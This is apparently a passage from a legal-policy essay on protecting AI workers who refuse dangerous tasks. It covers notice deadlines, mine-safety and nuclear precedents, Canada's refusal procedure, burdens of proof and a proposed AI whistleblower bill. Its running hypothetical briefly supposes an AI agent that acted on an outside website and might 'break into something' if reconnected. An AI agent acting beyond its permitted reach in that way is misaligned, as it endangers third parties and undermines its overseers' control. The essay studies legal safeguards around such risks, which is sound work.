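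Starting the time limit when the evaluator forms the belief could be just as unfair. The evaluator may have thought the agent dangerous a week earlier, when the team stopped the tests, so the limit would run while there was nothing to refuse. Beliefs are also hard to date, and lawyers would search the evaluator's private messages for the first sign of doubt.

The refusal is a better starting point, because both sides usually know when it happened and the employer loses no work before then. The worker must already hold the belief by then. In 1996, the Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which decides disputes under American mine safety law, reviewed the case of three miners whom Consolidation Coal had disciplined. FMSHRC recounts that a judge had rejected their claims because of their position "at the time of their refusal". If the evaluator's manager repeats the order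 on Thursday with new findings, declining again is a new refusal, and the evaluator should give a new explanation.

### Whether the limit covers both routes

A law might protect a refusal if the worker "notifies the employer of the reason or makes a protected disclosure within a reasonable time". The phrase "within a reasonable time" could apply to both the notice and the disclosure, or only to the disclosure.

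American courts have a rule of thumb for each reading. In *Lockhart v. United States* (2016), the Supreme Court attached a closing phrase only to the last item in a list. In *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), where the phrase followed two verbs joined by "or", the Court attached it to both. The sample clause looks more like the one in *Duguid*, but that statute had a comma before the phrase, which supported the broader reading.

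If the limit covers only disclosures, the clause sets no deadline for notice. The evaluator could argue that notice may come at any time, even in court papers a year later. The company could argue that a worker who refuses without explaining has given no notice and can no longer give it.

Moving the phrase solves the problem, because the worker must then, "within a reasonable time, either notify the employer of the reason or make a protected disclosure". Separate time limits for notice and disclosure would be better still, because they take different amounts of work. Telling a manager "I think the agent will break into something" takes a few seconds, but before disclosing to a regulator, the worker may need a lawyer to check who can receive the disclosure and whether it contains trade secrets.

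### Section 1139 and "forthwith"

Section 1139 of California's Labor Code lets most employees leave or stay away from a workplace during a disaster or a dangerous crime. The employee must notify the employer beforehand "when feasible", and otherwise afterwards "as soon as possible", according to FindLaw's copy of the statute.

The evaluator couldn't use section 1139 to refuse the restart. The section requires an evacuation order or extreme danger at the workplace, caused by natural forces or a criminal act, and a reasonable belief that being on the premises carries a real danger of death or serious injury. It excludes pandemics and exempts many kinds of workers, including first responders and people in the "defense industrial base sector", which might include some AI staff working for the Pentagon.

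The timing rule would be fairly easy to apply to AI work, but an AI clause should specify whether notice is a condition of protection or a separate duty. A court could read Section 1139 either way, because it puts the duty to notify in a different subdivision from the ban on retaliation and doesn't state that a worker who notifies late loses protection.

The International Labour Organization (ILO), a United Nations agency, uses a stricter word, "forthwith". Article 19(f) of its *Occupational Safety and Health Convention* (1981, Convention 155) calls for workplace arrangements under which a worker reports forthwith to the immediate supervisor any situation that the worker reasonably believes presents an imminent and serious danger to their life or health. Article 13 protects a worker who has left such a situation from "undue consequences".

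"Forthwith" means without delay, and the article has no exception for when reporting isn't feasible. The time appears to run from when the worker recognises the danger, while the second stage of section 1139 runs from when the worker leaves or fails to turn up. But the convention doesn't expressly require the worker to report before leaving. ILO (2009), a survey of how countries apply the convention, describes the right to leave as one of the most hotly debated issues in the drafting. In the final compromise, the drafters rejected the idea that workers need the employer's consent to stop.

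The survey nevertheless reads the two articles together, so that a worker is protected from discipline only after complying with the workplace's reporting arrangements. A worker who reports late could therefore lose that protection. National rules vary. In Cameroon, workers who leave without first informing the employer or the safety committee break their employment contracts. Dutch workers may stop only when the threat is so imminent that a supervisor cannot arrive in time.

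Convention 155 binds countries that ratify it, and the United States hasn't. In June 2022 the ILO's members declared a safe and healthy working environment a fundamental right at work, and their decision also covered the convention's status (ILO, 2023). This gives the convention more political weight, but an American evaluator still couldn't sue under it.

### How courts judge a reasonable time

The most useful American decisions on how quickly a worker must explain a refusal come from mining. The mine safety law protects miners who refuse work they reasonably and in good faith believe is unsafe, if they tell the mine's operator and give it a chance to respond.

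In 1982 FMSHRC upheld an award of back pay to Michael Dunmire and James Estle, miners at Northern Coal's Rienau No. 2 mine in Colorado, over a refusal to work. Under the commission's test, a miner should ordinarily explain the safety concern before refusing, if possible, but may sometimes do so reasonably soon afterwards. An emergency or an absent manager can justify a delay, and a miner may be excused from explaining at all if it would be futile. In *Charles Conatser v. Red Flame Coal* (1989), the commission likewise expected a miner to communicate a safety concern when reasonably possible.

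The test can be hard to meet when an employer acts fast. Brothers Dillard and Lonnie Smith serviced mine batteries for Reco. They refused to work underground because Dillard's required training had expired and Lonnie had never had any. Their foreman fired them immediately. In FMSHRC (1986), a judge found their refusals reasonable but dismissed their claims because neither had told Reco about the safety concern in time. The commission upheld that result in FMSHRC (1987). In a decision against a miner at U.S. Borax, summarised with FMSHRC (1999), a judge required workers to communicate a refusal before the employer disciplines them.

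Under that approach, a worker who is fired within a minute has only that minute to explain. A federal appeals court was more sympathetic in a 1988 decision, reproduced by Justia, about a miner named Simpson who had left the Black Joe Mine without giving his reasons. The commission had held that he therefore had no protection, and the court couldn't understand why it had refused to excuse his silence.

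Other areas of law take a similar approach. Under American commercial law, what counts as a reasonable time depends on the nature, purpose and circumstances of the action. Under the Labor Department's family leave rules, a worker who learns of the need for leave at short notice should tell the employer as soon as practicable, usually the same day or the next working day.

Notice of a refusal is meant to let the employer respond, so a court would probably consider whether the worker could reach a manager, whether the employer could still act on the explanation, and the reason for any delay. The evaluator works in the same building as the manager and can message them at any time. A few hours' delay to check the logs might be reasonable, but a week's silence would be hard to defend.

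### The evaluator's timeline

Here is the sequence with dates. The model is due for release on Friday 15 January.

- **Monday 11 January 2027, 10 a.m.:** The manager orders the evaluator to restart the agent with internet access on.
- **Monday, 2 p.m.:** The evaluator refuses without giving a reason.
- **Tuesday 12 January, 9 a.m.:** The company dismisses the evaluator for insubordination.
- **Wednesday 13 January, noon:** The evaluator emails the manager and the head of safety, explaining the danger.
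- **Wednesday 3 February:** The evaluator reports it to a regulator.

The email comes 46 hours after the refusal, and the report 23 days after the refusal. The table is only about timing, on the assumption that each rule otherwise covers the evaluator's task.

| Timing rule | Is Wednesday's email in time? | Is the February report in time? |
|---|---|---|
| Truck drivers: seek a correction before refusing | No | No |
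| Minnesota: explain that the order "is being refused" for that reason | Probably not | No |
| Section 1139: beforehand if feasible, otherwise as soon as possible | No, because the evaluator could have explained on Monday | No |
| ILO Convention 155: report "forthwith" | Probably not | No |
| Mine safety law: before if possible, sometimes reasonably soon after | Probably not, because the dismissal came first | No |
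| A reasonable time after refusing, for either route | Probably | Arguably |
| 72 hours after refusing, for either route | Yes, with 26 hours to spare | No, but the email is enough |
| California section 1102.5(c) and the July 2026 federal proposal: no timing condition | The worker needs no notice | The worker needs no report |

Even if the evaluator sent the email in time, the statute might not protect against Tuesday's dismissal. The evaluator can argue that the statute protected the refusal from Monday, provided notice followed, and that the email was that notice. On that reading, a company that dismissed someone before the notice deadline took the risk that notice would still come. The company can reply that it couldn't have punished the evaluator for a safety refusal when it had heard nothing about safety. The Smith brothers' case favours the company, though it applied a stricter timing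 rule.

A legislature should decide this expressly, because an employer could otherwise defeat any right to give notice afterwards by dismissing people quickly. The law could require the employer to ask for a reason before punishing a refusal. If the employer doesn't ask, the worker could have a week after the dismissal to explain, and the employer could then have a few days to reverse it without penalty. Section 1139 is loosely similar in that it gives employers a right to cure alleged violations in some lawsuits. If the company read Wednesday's email and still confirmed the dismissal, it could no longer claim that it didn't know the worker's reason.

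The February report can't have caused a dismissal three weeks earlier. It could still matter if the law covers former employees and the company retaliated again, perhaps by giving the evaluator a bad reference. The company might also have dismissed the evaluator on Tuesday because it expected such a report. California law also applies when an employer believes a worker has engaged or will engage in protected activity, according to CSUDH's *Whistleblower Protection Act*, a notice from a California state university.

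If the evaluator worked in New York, the report could go to the state's attorney general, whose secure portal accepts anonymous complaints. The attorney general invited AI workers to use it in September 2026, according to *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026). The three-week gap might even help there, because New York usually requires that the company get a chance to fix the problem before such a report, and Wednesday's email would have given it that chance.

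### A fixed limit or a flexible one

A fixed limit such as 72 hours would not suit either route very well, though it has the advantage of being clear. A worker can work out the deadline without a lawyer, and an employer that has heard nothing by then knows that any later notice would be late. The figure is also familiar in AI policy, because the FRONTIER Act would give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident.

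A 72-hour deadline for notifying the employer can be too long. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes staff concerns about rushed testing of OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. If a similarly rushed release were set for Friday, an evaluator who refused a task at 2 p.m. on Wednesday could wait until 2 p.m. on Saturday to explain why. By then the company would have missed its chance to fix the problem before release, and the public would have lost most of the benefit of the refusal.

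For a disclosure to a regulator, 72 hours is too short. A worker who refuses a task at 5 p.m. on a Friday would have one working day to find a lawyer and get advice on confidentiality. Ganz and Koch describe Third Opinion, a service that lets AI insiders consult independent experts anonymously without revealing confidential information. That could improve a report a good deal, but a worker with a Monday deadline might not have time for it. California's SB 53 gives developers, which have legal departments, 15 days to report most critical safety incidents, so it would be odd to give a single dismissed evaluator only three days.

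Requiring the worker to report quickly may also achieve little, because the recipient can take much longer to respond. Ganz and Koch note that the EU's whistleblower directive allows three months for substantive feedback on a report.

A flexible standard allows for illness, weekends and unreachable managers much better than a fixed deadline does. But an evaluator who guesses wrong about what a judge will consider reasonable could lose the whole claim, just as a mistake about the law can defeat a claim under *Nejadian*.

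California combines the two approaches in its rule on serious workplace injuries. Employers must report them "immediately", which means as soon as practically possible and within eight hours, according to the rule as quoted in a California Department of Industrial Relations decision about a company called Kenyon Plastering. The limit rises to 24 hours in exigent circumstances. An employer therefore has a fixed deadline but can't wait until then without a reason.

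When a harm appears slowly, the date the time limit starts matters more than its length. OnLabor raises emotional attachment to AI models and psychotic episodes, which might not appear until people have used a chatbot for months. An engineer might refuse in January to make a chatbot more affectionate, fearing that users will become dependent on it. The engineer can explain that fear immediately, but evidence that it was justified might not arrive until the following winter. The ILO's survey describes a similar difficulty with occupational diseases, whose causes are hard to prove because the diseases take so long to appear.

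A time limit that ran from the original order would also exclude an engineer who worked on the chatbot for months and refused to continue only after seeing the data. If the limit runs from the refusal, that engineer still has time to give notice. Reports of new evidence should have no time limit.

For AI work, a sensible rule would require workers to give notice when they refuse, if practicable, and otherwise by the end of the next working day. Workers who chose to make a disclosure could have 30 days, as at the Energy Department's laboratories, provided they promptly told the employer that they had a protected reason. Courts could extend either limit for a good reason, such as illness or an unreachable manager. The evaluator's Wednesday email would miss the ordinary deadline by a day, but it would still count because workers would get an extra week if their employer dismissed them without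 asking why they had refused.

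## What happens after a refusal, and how retaliation is proved

Protection for a refusal can end within days, once the employer has dealt with the hazard. If the employer dismisses the evaluator before then, a government agency or court has to work out why.

### When the employer can insist on the work

The usual American rule on when protection ends comes from *Pensyl v. Catalytic*, a 1984 nuclear decision. According to the US Department of Labor's digest, nuclear workers may refuse work while they have a good faith, reasonable belief that conditions are unsafe. The protection ends once responsible managers, and government inspectors where appropriate, have investigated the hazard, found conditions safe and adequately explained this to the worker. The Secretary of Labor read the nuclear whistleblower law as covering refusals because Congress had based it partly on mine safety law, and a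 Senate committee had said in 1977 that the mining protections should cover refusals of unsafe work.

An employer that doesn't explain why the work is safe can lose the case even if the work was safe. In *Sutherland v. Spray Systems* (1996), workers removing asbestos from a school worried that a new supervisor's way of sealing off the area might be unsafe for the children, who would return in a few weeks. The company showed that the job met federal and industry standards. The Secretary ruled that managers still should have met with the workers and explained why the new method suited this job, though they didn't have to debate which method was best.

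The employer doesn't have to convince the worker, however. Ted Eltzroth started at Amersham Medi-Physics in February 1997, inspecting radioactive iodine pellets with tweezers and leaded gloves. On his second day he put a radiation detector inside a glove, saw that radiation was getting through, and stopped inspecting. He had a degree in engineering physics, and that evening he calculated a dose of 1 to 1.5 rads an hour near the pellets. He believed the annual limit was 75 rads, which an inspector would have reached in 50 to 75 hours at that rate.

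Eltzroth's supervisor had already explained the shielding. The next day the company's radiation safety officer told Eltzroth that doses were well within the legal limits and offered him documents, which he didn't ask to see. When the supervisor spoke to him again, Eltzroth said he wouldn't inspect the pellets unless the company cut his exposure to zero. He asked for another night to think about it, and the company fired him.

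According to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Ted Eltzroth v. Amersham Medi-Physics, Inc* (1999), the law protected Eltzroth's first refusal, but three conversations in two days ended that protection. One member of the review board dissented, pointing out that Eltzroth had also worried about his unshielded forearms. The majority replied that nothing in the record showed he had told his supervisors about that worry.

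An evaluator who refused to reconnect the agent until the company proved it could never misbehave would be repeating Eltzroth's mistake. But Amersham had years of readings from badges its staff wore, and a legal limit to compare them with. An AI company has no such limit to cite, so its explanation should have to cover more. For example, the company could show what caused the agent's action on the outside website and how the agent behaved in reruns after the fix.

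The worker also has to respond to the employer's explanation. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Whistleblower Newsletter* (2007) describes why the welders in the Rocha pipeline case lost. They refused to install badly corroded gas pipe over an interstate highway, and the judge found their fear for the public reasonable. The companies and the state transport department checked with engineers, who confirmed that the pipe was acceptable, and the welders could cut back the pipe ends as far as they liked to find sound metal. They lost their protection when they didn't explain what was still wrong or ask more questions.

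The weakness of the *Pensyl* rule is that nobody tells the worker at the time whether the employer's explanation was good enough. Eltzroth got the board's answer in April 1999, more than two years after he lost his job.

### Canada's staged procedure

Sections 128 and 129 of the *Canada Labour Code* (1985) provide for an official decision while the refusal is still going on. They cover federally regulated employers such as banks and airlines.

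1. The employee refuses and reports the circumstances to the employer without delay.
2. The employer investigates immediately, with the employee present, and writes a report. If it agrees that there is a danger, it must act at once to protect employees.
3. If the problem remains, the employee may keep refusing and must report again, this time also to the workplace safety committee or representative. Where there is a committee, one member from the employees' side and one from the employer's side investigate.
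4. The employer decides whether there is a danger. An employee who disagrees may continue to refuse, and the employer must then inform the Head, the federal official who enforces this part of the code.
5. The Head investigates, unless the matter is trivial, in bad faith or better suited to another procedure. The employee may refuse throughout the investigation.
6. If the Head finds a danger, the employee may refuse until the employer complies with the Head's directions. If the Head finds none, or declines to investigate, the right to refuse ends. An employee has 10 days to appeal against a finding of no danger.

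The code also requires the employer to keep paying employees affected by the stoppage until the work resumes or their shift ends, an issue the U.S. Supreme Court left open in *Whirlpool*. The employer can give them reasonable alternative work in the meantime. It can reclaim the wages only if, after all appeals, the employee is found to have known that the refusal had no basis. The employer can avoid paying for the next shift by giving employees an hour's notice not to come in.

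During the Head's investigation, the employer may give the task to someone else only if that person is qualified and knows about the refusal and the reasons for it. The employer must also have reasonable grounds to believe that the replacement won't be in danger. That last condition would achieve nothing in the evaluator's case, since a colleague who restarts the agent is in no danger. An AI version of the rule should require reasonable grounds to believe that the task won't endanger anyone.

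The evaluator couldn't use the Canadian right itself, because the danger must be to the employee or a colleague. The definition of danger is otherwise fairly broad. PSAC, a Canadian public service union, quotes it as covering an "imminent or serious" threat to life or health, so a serious threat doesn't have to be imminent.

### Who could inspect an AI danger

Canada's procedure depends on an official who can visit the workplace and decide whether the danger exists. For an AI danger, that official would need access to the model and its logs, the skill to rerun a test, independence from the developer and the legal power to enforce a decision. No American body is known to have all of these.

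The company's head of safety has access and could act the same afternoon, much as Amersham's radiation safety officer did, but works for the employer. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department suspend a model, but only for an imminent catastrophic risk. A state attorney general's office is independent but staffed mostly by lawyers.

Outside evaluation organisations, which already test frontier models before release, probably come closest. But their access depends on the company's goodwill, and Sayidali and colleagues warn that a lab can use its access rules to cut off a researcher who finds something inconvenient. A statute would have to guarantee access until the inspection ended.

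One workable arrangement would keep Canada's stages but add short deadlines. The head of safety could have one working day to investigate and explain the result in writing. If the evaluator still refused, an outside tester from a regulator-approved list could have five working days to decide whether the restart posed a substantial and specific danger. The law would protect the refusal until the tester decided.

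A refusal would delay only the disputed internet connection. But if the company couldn't finish testing without it, one worried employee could hold up a release for a week. Employers would have a serious objection to that, so the tester should be able to dismiss a flimsy refusal on the first day.

### What each side has to prove

Most modern federal whistleblower laws divide the burden of proof between the employee and the employer, and this applies if the company fires the evaluator while the law still protects the refusal. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act uses the version Congress wrote for aviation workers, 49 U.S.C. 42121(b).

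The worker has to show that the law protected what they did, that the employer knew about it, that the employer then took action against them, and that the protected activity was a contributing factor in that decision. They must prove that each of these is more likely than not. An evaluator who explained on Monday why they were refusing a task, and received a dismissal letter for insubordination on Tuesday, can prove most of this from the letter. The remaining dispute is whether the law protected the refusal.

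Subtler punishments are harder to prove. In *Jones v. United States Enrichment* (2004), a nuclear worker complained that supervisors had failed to train him, shunned him and given him unfair ratings before choosing whom to lay off. The board observed that bad management isn't retaliation, and he lost because he couldn't show that the supervisors had acted because of his protected activity.

"Contributing factor" is a deliberately low standard. The Labor Department has described it as lower than the "motivating" or "substantial" factor that discrimination cases sometimes require. Sarbanes-Oxley, the corporate fraud law, uses the same aviation rules. In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a worker suing under Sarbanes-Oxley need not prove that the employer meant to retaliate.

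The employer can still win by showing, with clear and convincing evidence, that it would have taken the same action without the protected activity. This is a higher standard of proof than the worker has to meet. If a judge thought the company was 60 per cent likely to have fired the evaluator anyway, that would meet the ordinary standard but probably not this one.

The higher standard helped a nuclear worker named Tipton in 2006. His employer had called him in for hours that would have exceeded the federal overtime limit, and he repeatedly asked for the letter that the rule required for an exception. The board found that the company had been hostile to the rule and had given false reasons for firing him, so the company couldn't meet its burden of proof.

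The AI bill may not offer the same help in court. It applies the aviation burdens to complaints filed with the Secretary of Labor, but its provisions on lawsuits cover only jury trials and time limits. Sarbanes-Oxley expressly applies the aviation burdens to lawsuits too. A judge might do the same under the AI bill, or might read "because of" as requiring the worker to prove that the dismissal wouldn't have happened otherwise. Adding one sentence to the bill would close this gap, which Gitau and colleagues don't mention when they praise the bill's burden of proof.

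### When the protected act is undone work

The employer's defence poses a particular problem for a worker who refused a task. Suppose an engineer reports a danger and the company later fires the engineer, citing six missed deadlines. To test the defence, a court asks whether the company would have fired the engineer for those missed deadlines without the report. It can check whether the company fires other people for missing six.

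To imagine events without the evaluator's refusal, a court has to decide what the evaluator would have done instead. If the evaluator would have run the test, the company would have had no reason to dismiss them, and its defence fails. If the evaluator would have left the test undone for an unprotected reason, such as boredom, the company would probably have dismissed them anyway, and its defence succeeds.

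A refusal clause would be almost worthless if courts compared the evaluator with someone who ignored instructions out of boredom, because nearly every employer would dismiss that person. The company could easily argue for this comparison by producing its disciplinary records and saying, truthfully, that it treats all undone work alike. The evaluator would then have to persuade the court that the comparison was wrong. A statute should settle this by providing that an employer can't use the undone task itself as its independent reason.

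The board in *Eltzroth* ruled that the company had fired the worker for refusing to do the job it hired him for, not for his safety complaints. That distinction made sense only because his refusal had already lost its protection. If a court drew it while a refusal was still protected, it would protect the complaint but let the employer punish the refusal.

Even under a well-drafted clause, the company could argue that it punished the evaluator for the way they refused. In *Lee v. Parker-Hannifin*, one member of the board would have ruled against the man who padlocked the evaporator because the company had objected to his insubordination, not to his concern for the law. The Labor Department allows some leeway for impulsive behaviour but weighs it against the employer's need for order. An evaluator who changed the agent's password so that nobody else could restart it would give the company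 a second, fairly good reason for punishing them.

The evaluator's best answer may be evidence of how the company treated colleagues. The Secretary noted in *Pensyl* that an employer's treatment of others who refused assignments is relevant when its motives are in dispute. If a colleague skipped the same test because of a heavy workload and got only a reminder, the company would struggle to show that it always dismisses people for leaving tests undone.

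### Filing deadlines and the bill's own text

A strong claim is useless if the worker files it late. The table compares the deadlines for complaining to the Labor Department.

| Law | Deadline after the retaliation | When the worker can sue in federal court |
|---|---|---|
| Occupational Safety and Health Act | 30 days | Never; only the department can sue |
| Nuclear | 180 days | After a year without a final decision |
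| Trucks and railroads | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision |
| Consumer products and consumer finance | 180 days | After 210 days without a final decision, or sooner after a written finding |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | 90 days, under the aviation rules | After 180 days without a final decision |

If an evaluator were dismissed on 12 January 2027, a 30-day limit would expire on 11 February, a 90-day limit on 12 April, and a 180-day limit on 11 July.

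The AI bill's 90-day deadline for complaints is easy to miss because the number doesn't appear in its text. Gitau and colleagues summarise the bill's limitation period as six years from the retaliation or three years from discovering the relevant facts, "whichever is later", with a maximum of ten years. In the version before the U.S. House of Representatives, those periods apply only to lawsuits. A worker must complain to the Secretary of Labor before suing, and that complaint follows the aviation rules, which set the 90-day deadline. Someone who relied on the summary and waited a year to complain would probably have lost the claim.

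The bill bars a lawsuit brought more than six years after the retaliation "or" more than three years after the worker knew, or should have known, the relevant facts. Read literally, this ends the claim when the first of the two limits expires. Advocates read it as "whichever is later," but those words aren't in the bill. An evaluator who was dismissed in January 2027 and knew the facts that day would have until January 2030 to sue on the literal reading, and until January 2033 on the advocates' reading.

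The advocates' argument is reasonable, because the bill's ten-year maximum would be pointless if no claim could survive after six years. But Congress has written the rule they describe more explicitly elsewhere. The False Claims Act, which deals with fraud against the government, has similar periods and expressly applies whichever "occurs last". Adding those words to the AI bill would remove the doubt.

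### Pay, shares, visas and arbitration

A worker who won under the bill would get their job back with the same seniority, twice the lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal fees.

Reinstatement can take more than a decade. Marvin Hobby brought a nuclear-industry case against Georgia Power in 1990, and a federal appeals court was still considering his reinstatement in 2002. According to the US Department of Labor, the court called reinstatement an important deterrent, and the order included training to help him return. An AI evaluator might also need retraining after two years away.

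The aviation rules let the Labor Department order reinstatement early, once it finds reasonable cause to believe the worker. But in *Gulden v. Exxon Mobil* (2024), an appeals court held that judges couldn't enforce these early orders under Sarbanes-Oxley. Gitau and colleagues want the AI bill to let courts issue injunctions at the same stage, so that workers could keep their jobs during the case.

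Double back pay would be worth much less to workers at AI companies if it excluded equity, because much of their pay is in shares. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures showing median total pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. An engineer out of work for a year would receive about $1.1 million if back pay included equity. If it covered only cash, the award would be between about $480,000 and $620,000, and the doubling would do little more than replace the lost shares.

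The bill doesn't mention equity, and courts have disagreed about whether to compensate workers for unvested shares. A California court held in *Shah v. Skillz* that stock options aren't wages. Gitau and colleagues would add equity to the definition of back pay. Sayidali and colleagues would expressly define taking back a worker's shares as retaliation, which matters for workers who have already left.

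Even the larger award might not deter a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars. Gitau and colleagues therefore propose a fine of up to 1 per cent of worldwide annual revenue for each violation. For a company with annual revenue of $5 billion, the maximum would be $50 million per violation.

After losing a job, a worker on an H-1B visa, the most common kind for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. The bill would make them wait at least 180 days before suing. Gitau and colleagues propose treating the withdrawal of sponsorship as retaliation when it is a response to protected activity. Under their proposal, a worker who made a credible case would get permission to stay and work for up to two years, renewable while the complaint was pending. Granting permission before retaliation was proved might tempt some people to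 file weak complaints, but permission that arrived after the worker had left would be of little use.

The bill also prevents employers from forcing these claims into arbitration, where disputes are heard in private. The ban covers only the rights in the bill, which don't include a right to refuse. An evaluator with an arbitration agreement who sued over a refusal under California's section 1102.5 might therefore still have to arbitrate. Adding a refusal clause to the bill would extend the ban to refusals.

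### The proposed 90-day presumption

Gitau and colleagues also propose that if an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of protected activity, the law should presume that the activity was the reason unless the employer proves otherwise. They took the idea from SB 497, a California law that added a similar presumption to section 1102.5 in 2024. California's presumption already covers refusals under that section, but only if the task was illegal.

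Timing alone is weak evidence of retaliation without a presumption. The US Department of Labor describes a worker named Barry, who lost his job one month after engaging in protected activity. He failed to prove retaliation because his employer said it had eliminated the position to save money. Under the proposal, the employer would have had to prove this explanation rather than Barry disprove it, though the employer might still have succeeded.

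The presumption that the employer acted because of the refusal would do little for an evaluator whose dismissal letter already gives that reason. It wouldn't show that the evaluator's belief was reasonable or that the protection was still in force on Tuesday. It would help more if the company waited until March and then moved the evaluator to a dead-end project, citing a reorganisation.

An employer can also wait out a fixed period. If a worker refused a task on 11 January, the presumption would expire on 11 April, and the company could hold back its criticism until an annual review in May. Later protected acts might restart the period. In *Bobreski v. J. Givoo Consultants* (2011), a company turned down a former worker for a job about seven years after his original safety reports. The board held that the gap was much shorter than it looked, because he was still pursuing a whistleblower case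 against another company, and doing so was itself protected.

Employers could fairly worry that a worker expecting a bad review would refuse a task to gain 90 days of protection. But the worker would still need a reasonable belief that the task was dangerous or illegal, and the employer could rebut the presumption with a written record of poor work from before the refusal. This would be harder if the employer started keeping the record only after the refusal.
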